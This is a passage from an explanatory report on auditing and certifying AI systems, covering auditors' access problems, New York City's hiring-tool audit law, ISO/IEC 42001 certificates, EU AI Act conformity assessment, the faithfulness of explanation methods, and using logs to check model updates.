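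There are many standards, but they are of limited help. Many were statements of principle, and just 8% of the tools in this group came with code or data. Some interviewees found the standards too vague to use, and others complained that checklists focused on fairness and neglected everything else.

Limited access to data was one of the most common complaints. One interviewee said companies usually let in only those who are "willing to say nice things" about the technology. Some platforms make auditors disclose what they plan to test, which could give a company time to prepare. Auditors who collect their own data risk retaliation. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were auditing its advertising with data from volunteers. One journalist still preferred to work from outside, because a system affects people through its outputs and inside access can show an auditor very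 little.

Once auditors have the data, they still have to interpret it. A government auditor said that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns meant and which could sensibly be joined. Ojewale and colleagues found no tool designed to help with this. A consistent case number across all logs might save the bank's auditors more time than a better explanation method.

The auditors also had doubts about explanations. SHAP, an explanation method, was the most popular performance-analysis tool on GitHub, a site where developers share code, but one interviewee wasn't convinced that some methods in monitoring and validation tools were valid. Another warned that changing a model's inputs can produce combinations that no real user would have. Outsiders also have a harder time checking how proprietary tools work, and about 42% of the explanation tools were proprietary, compared with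 22% of all the tools.

The catalogue covers mainly English-language tools from Western organisations and ends in September 2023, so it misses newer tools for language models and agents. The researchers also recruited interviewees through their own contacts. Even so, the complaints about access are plausible, because companies still decide what most auditors can see.

### A prototype for outside assurance

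Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a more standard procedure. They use "assurance" for an examination that covers how people built a system as well as what it does, and that ideally happens at several points in its life. Their prototype has four parts:

- a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, from the decision to use AI to monitoring it in use
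- interview questions for each role, including the people who use the system and those it affects
- a "maturity matrix", which rates each aspect of the work as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading
- a template for the final report

The matrix rates the process and the outcome separately. A bank might consult its loan officers carefully and still build a system that doesn't fit their work. The whole system then gets one of four grades. The lowest is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", so a company can't get a better grade by withholding its records.

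The researchers tried the procedure on two real systems. They interviewed four employees about a tool for tagging business documents, which a large company had already abandoned, and seven people about a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation and asked for their views.

The interviews revealed problems that a log of outputs would not show. The company had built the tagging tool partly because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, and one designer described it as "something that no one was asking for". A user at the housing agency wanted to know how the tool affected people later on but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on that tool, and one interviewee found it hard to answer questions about work from long ago. An audit trail would help because it doesn't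 depend on memory.

However, the researchers collected no data, performance records or documentation from either system, so they tested the interviews but not the half of the procedure that relies on technical evidence. They also applied their own method, so the trials don't show whether two auditors would give the same system the same grade. One expert couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to outside assurance. Part of the funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that could benefit if the practice spreads.

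### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or selects candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers that use such software must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software.

The auditor has to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives this example. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American employment regulators have long used 0.8 as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and comply.

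*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. New York City's Local Law 144 covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives a score, so when they find no audit report, they can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt. The paper calls this "null compliance".

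Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But in a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. An employer might reasonably think it safer not to publish, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination lawsuit.

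Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find, which appeared in 44 reports. Many lacked data on candidates' race or sex, which can change the result. Suppose that, in the example above, another 40 candidates didn't state their sex and ten of them advanced. The published impact ratio would still be 0.8, but the ratio for all candidates would be 0.71 if those 40 were all women and 0.93 if they were all men.

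Past audit reports were not reliably preserved. The researchers knew of no central collection kept by the city, and some employers or auditors overwrote each year's report by posting the next one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers could verify the data they had taken from it. A candidate who wanted to know how a tool had performed in the year it rejected her might find only the following year's figures.

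One problem is that the law regulates employers, but most of them rent their tools from vendors who hold the data. *Pramana* (2026) notes that auditing a black-box hiring tool means reconstructing each candidate's score from logs afterwards. An employer may not have those logs to give its auditor.

Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law in its first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when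 they looked at the same companies.

The department had relied mainly on complaints, but a candidate is unlikely to complain about a tool she doesn't know exists. *Null Compliance* had described the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller disagreed, as Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. (Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells these audits, so stricter enforcement would be good for business.)

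Enforcement may now become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more staff, a research and analytics division, and a new commissioner, formerly a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, whose early priorities include algorithmic decisions. More investigators would help, but they would still have to find out how much weight each employer gives its software to show that the law applied.

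### Whether a paid auditor can be independent

Critics worry that companies buy audits to make weak systems look respectable, which they call "audit washing". New York's experience supports this concern, since employers chose and paid their auditors and some apparently withheld bad results. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues more optimistically that public audits and certificates encourage companies to improve, because customers and investors can see the results. That may be true when companies have to publish their results, but customers learn very little from a good audit if the company could have withheld a bad one.

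Evidence from pollution control suggests that how auditors are paid strongly affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their emissions. In an experiment reported in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Measuring smoke is simpler than judging a loan model, but auditors have the same incentive to please a client in both cases. A financial regulator could copy the scheme by charging every bank a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

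People more often propose remedies that would solve other problems. Accreditation would help exclude incompetent auditors, and some of the experts Kim and colleagues consulted worried about uneven skills and judgements. But an accredited firm still wants its client's business next year. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's leading accounting firms when it approved Enron's misleading accounts.

Published criteria would make audits comparable and make it harder for a company to choose only tests that make it look good. The criteria have to define what the audit covers as well as the formula it uses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's rules specify the impact ratio but not whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds criteria on governance and risk assessment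 to the statistical test. For the bank, such criteria might include whether officers actually review borderline scores.

Guaranteed access is probably the most important of these three remedies, because even a skilled auditor with excellent criteria can do little without the log. The right of access would have to cover the software firm as well as the bank. Some of the auditors Ojewale and colleagues interviewed doubted that even this would work, since platforms forced to open their data had found ways to make it useless. A law could address this by treating inadequate access as a failed audit, much as the assurance prototype does, instead of letting the auditor quietly narrow the scope.

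Access is also central to a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues for auditing the developers of the most capable AI models. Outside auditors would get secure access to unpublished information so that they could verify developers' claims about safety and security. The proposal has four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. A developer that kept the only copy of its logs would probably struggle to reach the top level, because auditors would have nothing to check the logs against.

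## What a certificate can and cannot show

The audit report on the bank's March decisions might run to a hundred pages, and few customers would read it. A certificate fits on one page, so it is easier to show to a customer, but it leaves out most of what the certifier learned. Certifiers can approve an organisation, a product or a person. Any of these certificates could be in order while the bank refused the applicant by mistake:

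| Who or what the certifier approves | What the certifier examines | How the refusal could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's management of AI | Policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and some records | Staff follow every procedure, but none tells them to check typed figures against the forms |
| One version of the scoring model | Accuracy, documentation and behaviour in tests | The model works as intended on a 4 that should be 14 |
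| A loan officer or auditor | Exam results and experience | She is competent but never sees the case |

### Certifying how a company manages AI

The best-known AI certificate is for organisations and attests that a company meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023. The standard's opening clauses, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, require a company to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, and assess the risks of its systems, including the possible effects on people. But the company decides which of its activities to include and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

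An annex lists 38 controls, or measures for managing risk. One is that a company should keep event logs at least while a system is in use. The company can leave out a control if it explains why in a document called a statement of applicability. So the bank could get a certificate for its customer-service chatbot alone, or include lending and argue that it doesn't need some of the controls.

The Danish software company Auditdata holds a typical certificate (Auditdata, 2026). It covers the use of AI in software development, consulting and internal work, "in accordance with" a statement of applicability dated 12 March 2026. A customer who wants to know which controls the company left out has to ask for that statement. The certificate's terms also prohibit using it to label products or services, so the company can't present it as approval of its software.

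AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, according to CEPA, a think tank. CEPA points out that these don't guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude. A certificate can also be limited to certain services. AWS announced in November 2024 that its certificate covered four named services. If the bank rented a model through one of the four, it would know that an outsider had examined how AWS manages the service, but it would still have to test the loan memos itself.

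### Who checks the certifiers

ISO writes standards but doesn't issue certificates. Private certification bodies issue them, and national accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain, check the certifiers. DQS, a certifier that ANAB has accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, describes the criteria for accreditation as competence, impartiality and consistent auditing. The accreditation body therefore judges how the certifier works and doesn't repeat the audit of every client.

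Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) found that companies could buy AI management certificates for about 19 months before ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers, came out in July 2025. Until then, accreditation bodies had to rely on more general requirements. The early certificates aren't worthless, but certifiers in 2024 met different requirements from those in 2026, which matters to a buyer comparing their certificates.

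Buyers also have trouble checking a certificate. When Tesseract Academy searched the public UKAS register, it found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001, nine months after the certifier BSI had announced that UKAS had accredited it for that standard. An international database of certificates exists, but nobody can use it to list the certificates that a particular certifier has issued. Tesseract Academy advises buyers to ask for the certificate number, the statement of applicability, and the date on which the certifier gained accreditation for this standard. (It sells checks of this kind, but the advice costs nothing to follow.)

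Few companies seem to have a certificate. NovelVista, a training company, cites industry estimates of about 350 worldwide by mid-2026 and notes that ISO keeps no official count. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the older standard for information security. Even if the estimate of 350 is ten times too low, certification can't yet have had much effect on how most companies keep records. More companies may follow, since 26% of the business leaders in a survey that BSI cited in 2025 said their organisation was taking steps to align with the newer standard.

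### Which systems providers may assess themselves

The EU AI Act has its own procedure, called conformity assessment, in which someone checks a high-risk system against the Act before the provider puts it on the market. For many systems, that someone is the provider. European Commission's *Article 43* and the July 2026 amendments, which Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, divide the work like this:

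| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring, hiring and most other stand-alone uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices and toys | Whoever the law on that product requires, which may be a notified body or the manufacturer |

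A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to do these assessments. The software firm that sells the bank its scoring model doesn't need one. Under the procedure in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the firm itself checks that its quality management meets the Act, that its technical documentation shows the system meets the requirements, and that it developed the system as documented. A credit model can therefore pass its conformity assessment without an outside inspection, though someone who hears that it passed might assume there was one.

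The Commission can extend outside assessment to credit and hiring systems without a new law, but it must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies. It would need evidence of how self-assessed systems behave in use, which is a good reason for authorities to ask for logs.

Harmonised standards give providers a more definite target. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write them, reviews them, and publishes references in the EU's Official Journal to those it accepts. A provider that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

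The first such standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC announced in July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't give the same benefit. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that the EU's AI Office said in May 2024 that the international standard was not fully aligned with the Act. For example, the Act requires a strategy for complying with the law, and BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) shows no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001.

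EN 18286, too, covers only quality management. A firm that follows it can presume that its procedures are adequate, but not that its logs are complete or that anyone can interpret its model's output. The provider of a face-recognition system also can't skip assessment by a notified body by following EN 18286, because that option depends on standards for the system itself. The European logging standard is still a draft.

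The public has seen little of how the standards bodies make these choices. In late November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness. Openness matters more here than it might for a standard on the strength of a bolt, because a committee that decides what counts as an adequate explanation also decides what a refused applicant will be told.

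### The evidence that certifiers take on trust

An explanation can look like good evidence and still be wrong, which makes explanation methods a particular problem for certifiers. For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts on explainable AI (XAI) and certification between January and March 2024. Most of the research team worked at Fraunhofer, a German applied research organisation. The team recruited the experts through its own contacts in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, so the results are expert opinion from one region.

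The experts valued explanations for finding bias and errors during development, and for checking whether a model's behaviour was plausible. They expected explanations to be much less useful for assuring that a system is safe. Some saw almost no role for them in certification. Others, especially those who had used explanations successfully, wanted them as one small piece of evidence alongside tests and human inspection. Nearly all thought that nobody can truly measure explainability, or at least not without user studies.

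Two of the experts made a more basic objection. Certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the requirements of a standard, but they assume the evidence is true, and no step in the process tests that assumption.

Suppose a standard requires a bank to record the main reason for every refusal. The certifier draws 300 refusals and finds that each has an explanation from SHAP, a widely used tool, so the bank passes. If the certifier had also replaced the named factor with a typical value and rerun the model, the score might have hardly changed in 40 cases. The bank would then have recorded 40 false reasons, even though nobody lied, the engineers ran SHAP correctly, and the certifier found the records the standard required.

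Certifiers already know that manufacturers sometimes cheat. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland was approving its quality system. TÜV visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never examined the implants or the company's business records. One patient argued in court that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to examine devices or business records, but had to act if they saw signs that a device might not comply. The EU has since made unannounced visits compulsory for medical devices.

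An unannounced visit can catch a manufacturer that hides the wrong silicone, but it won't reveal an unfaithful explanation, because the bank believes the explanation and has nothing to hide. Fresz and colleagues ask who should then be responsible. With current methods, manufacturers can hardly guarantee that their explanations are correct, and certifiers would need a deep knowledge of AI to check how they were produced.

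For a scoring model, the bank and the certifier could reasonably split the work. The bank would submit each explanation with the result of a rerun, and the certifier would repeat a sample of the reruns. The certifier would need access to the model and someone who can change one number in a file, but not general expertise in explanation methods. Checking a language model's explanations this way would be harder.

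Another expert pointed out that testers of ordinary software assume one case can stand for many similar ones. If a programmer writes a rule that refuses anyone with more than three late payments, testing one applicant with three late payments and another with four checks the rule fairly well. A trained model has no such written rule. It might approve someone who earns $40,000 and refuse someone who earns $40,100, so a certifier who tests a few cases learns less about the rest.

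### Why companies want thresholds

Companies want certification to be more concrete. *AI Certification*, by Fresz, Brajovic and Huber, summarises this study together with earlier work with German firms in industries such as cars, finance and food. Those firms treated Fraunhofer's *AI Assessment Catalog* as the de facto standard, but it runs to about 160 pages and is mainly for assessing a finished system, so it gave developers little help while they were building one. The firms also weren't sure that following it would satisfy the AI Act. They wanted specific tools, step-by-step instructions and clear performance thresholds.

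Some qualities of an explanation are easier to measure than others, so a certifier could meet some of the demand for thresholds despite the experts' view that explainability can't be measured. To test one aspect of faithfulness, for example, it could require that, in at least 285 of 300 sampled refusals, replacing the stated reason with a typical value lowers the estimated risk by a set amount. Finding out whether applicants understand the letter, or can use it to spot a mistake, would require a study of users.

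A badly chosen threshold could make things worse. If the standard set a minimum for how often SHAP and LIME agree, companies could meet it without making their explanations any more faithful. The standard would also have to forbid a bank from replacing each factor with whatever value moves the score most. A good standard could solve these problems, and they seem less serious than having no threshold, which lets every company call its own explanations adequate.

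The experts had more hope for formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a model has a certain property. A firm might prove, for instance, that a higher income never lowers an applicant's chance of approval if everything else stays the same. A certifier could rely on that proof more safely than on thousands of SHAP charts, although the proof would cover only that property. Some experts also recommended simple models that people can read, which would give a certifier the actual rules instead of an approximation.

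### What logs could add

Logs can show whether a company followed the process it was certified for. For example, a certifier checking the bank's rule about reviewing scores within five points of the limit can read the policy, interview an officer and watch a review, and might find no problems. But the log might show that 2,000 of March's scores fell within five points of the limit, that officers opened only 1,400 of those files, and that they closed 500 of the files they opened within ten seconds.

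*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into controls, which concern how an organisation works, such as its documentation and safeguards, and tests, which measure what a system does. It classes both tamper-evident logs and a person's ability to override the system as controls.

Classifying the log as a control is sensible, but a certifier who treats it only as a control might confirm that it exists and check nothing else. The certifier could also test it, by changing an old entry in a copy of the log and seeing whether the bank's software detects the change, or by sending ten made-up applications through the system and checking that all ten appear in the log. Both tests would be quick, and they would catch a log that was designed to be tamper-evident but whose tamper detection was never turned on.

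As in an audit, the certifier also needs a second record to compare the log with. In the PIP case, the supplier's invoices could have been that record, because another company had copies.

### A model update after certification

A certifier examines a company on particular dates, and models change between those dates. Suppose the software firm assesses version 4.0 of its loan model in January 2028, and the bank starts using it. In June the firm releases version 4.1, which uses the same forty inputs but has been retrained on newer loans.

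The bank's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate stays valid because it covers the bank's management of AI, not the model itself. The standard does call for a new risk assessment when something significant changes. The certifier normally returns once a year for a shorter check, called a surveillance audit. If the next audit is in April 2029, version 4.1 could by then have decided ten months of applications, which is 300,000 at the bank's usual rate.

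The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Broadly, this is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A provider whose system keeps learning in use can avoid repeated assessments by describing the expected changes in its technical documentation beforehand.

Say the firm's documentation allows quarterly retraining within two limits. No more than 2% of decisions on a stored set of 10,000 applications may change, and the impact ratio between age groups must stay at 0.80 or above. The firm runs the stored applications through both versions:

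| Result on 10,000 stored applications | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Decisions that differ from version 4.0 | – | 350 |
| Impact ratio between age groups | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The approval rate hasn't changed, because the new version refuses 175 people whom the old one approved and approves 175 whom the old one refused. Anyone who checked only that rate would miss these changes. The rerun shows that 3.5% of decisions changed and that younger applicants now do worse, so version 4.1 breaks both limits. The firm can't treat it as a planned change, and if the change affects compliance, it needs a new assessment.

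The firm should also repeat its tests of the explanations, since reasons that were faithful to version 4.0 may be wrong for version 4.1.

This arrangement is weak because the firm both decides whether to reassess the model and does the reassessment. It has customers waiting for version 4.1 and may prefer to call the change minor. The bank can protect itself by logging the model's version with every decision and blocking any version it has not approved. It can also run a few hundred stored cases through the model every night. If the scores change while the version number stays the same, the firm has altered something without telling the bank.

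The same check works for a rented language model if the bank first measures how much the model's answers vary from night to night. For an agent, the bank would have to repeat the check whenever someone changes the instructions or adds a tool, which could be every week. Because a yearly certificate suits such a system poorly, AIUC-1, a standard for agents that a startup launched in 2025, requires certified companies to repeat technical tests at least every quarter. The startup also arranges insurance for agents, so it has some reason to care whether they fail.

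### Whether certification rewards evidence or paperwork

Certification could encourage companies to keep better records because customers notice certificates. The German firms gave building trust as a main reason for wanting certification. If banks asked software suppliers for a certificate, and certifiers asked for logs, the engineers who want to build those logs would find it easier to get a budget.

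*Situated Accountability* (Henriksen, Enni and Bechmann, 2021), the best account of what happens inside a company, is less encouraging. From late 2018 to early 2020, one of the researchers followed a Scandinavian firm of about 30 people that developed AI for healthcare, while it obtained an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and prepared for ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical devices. The staff were keen to get certified. But managers saw the preparation as something to get "done" so that everyone could go back to work, and it seemed to have little effect on how the developers built AI.

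The firm's director also could find no European guidance on applying ISO 13485 to AI and planned to rely on American guidelines instead. The director complained that certifiers had too few people who understood data modelling, and that audits assumed a fixed specification even though the firm's data kept changing. Henriksen and colleagues suggest that these experiences may have led the firm to follow the standards only on paper.

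Yet the same developers had built an advanced log to trace their development process, mainly on their own initiative, because they believed hospitals wouldn't buy from a firm that couldn't account for its work. The certification process didn't prompt the log and doesn't seem to have rewarded it. This evidence comes from one small firm, and its certificates were for information security and medical devices, so ISO/IEC 42001 may work better.

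Jose Bishop, who runs an Australian certification company, has described the same problem. He told IT Brief Australia that businesses have long seen certification as something they need to stay competitive rather than a way to improve. He was announcing a service that he said would be different.

Whether a certificate rewards good record-keeping depends on what a company has to do to get it. If a bank can pass by showing well-written policies, it will hire people who write policies well. If the certifier instead picks 20 old decisions at random and asks the bank to reconstruct each one by the end of the day, a bank with a good audit trail could do it easily. But a bank with complete records for only 90% of its decisions would have about a 12% chance of reconstructing all 20 (0.9²⁰), however good its policies were.

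This would also be fairer to small suppliers. CEPA's article warns that they may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors, especially if they need both the international and the European standard. A small firm that logs its decisions automatically could pass a reconstruction test without a consultant, while a large firm with a 200-page manual but no logs would fail.

Certifiers are unlikely to make their audits this demanding on their own, because companies choose their certifier and could go to an easier one. The requirement would have to be in the rules that all accredited certifiers follow, or in the contracts of large customers. A bank buying a loan model can ask the supplier to reconstruct 20 past decisions before signing, without waiting for either change.
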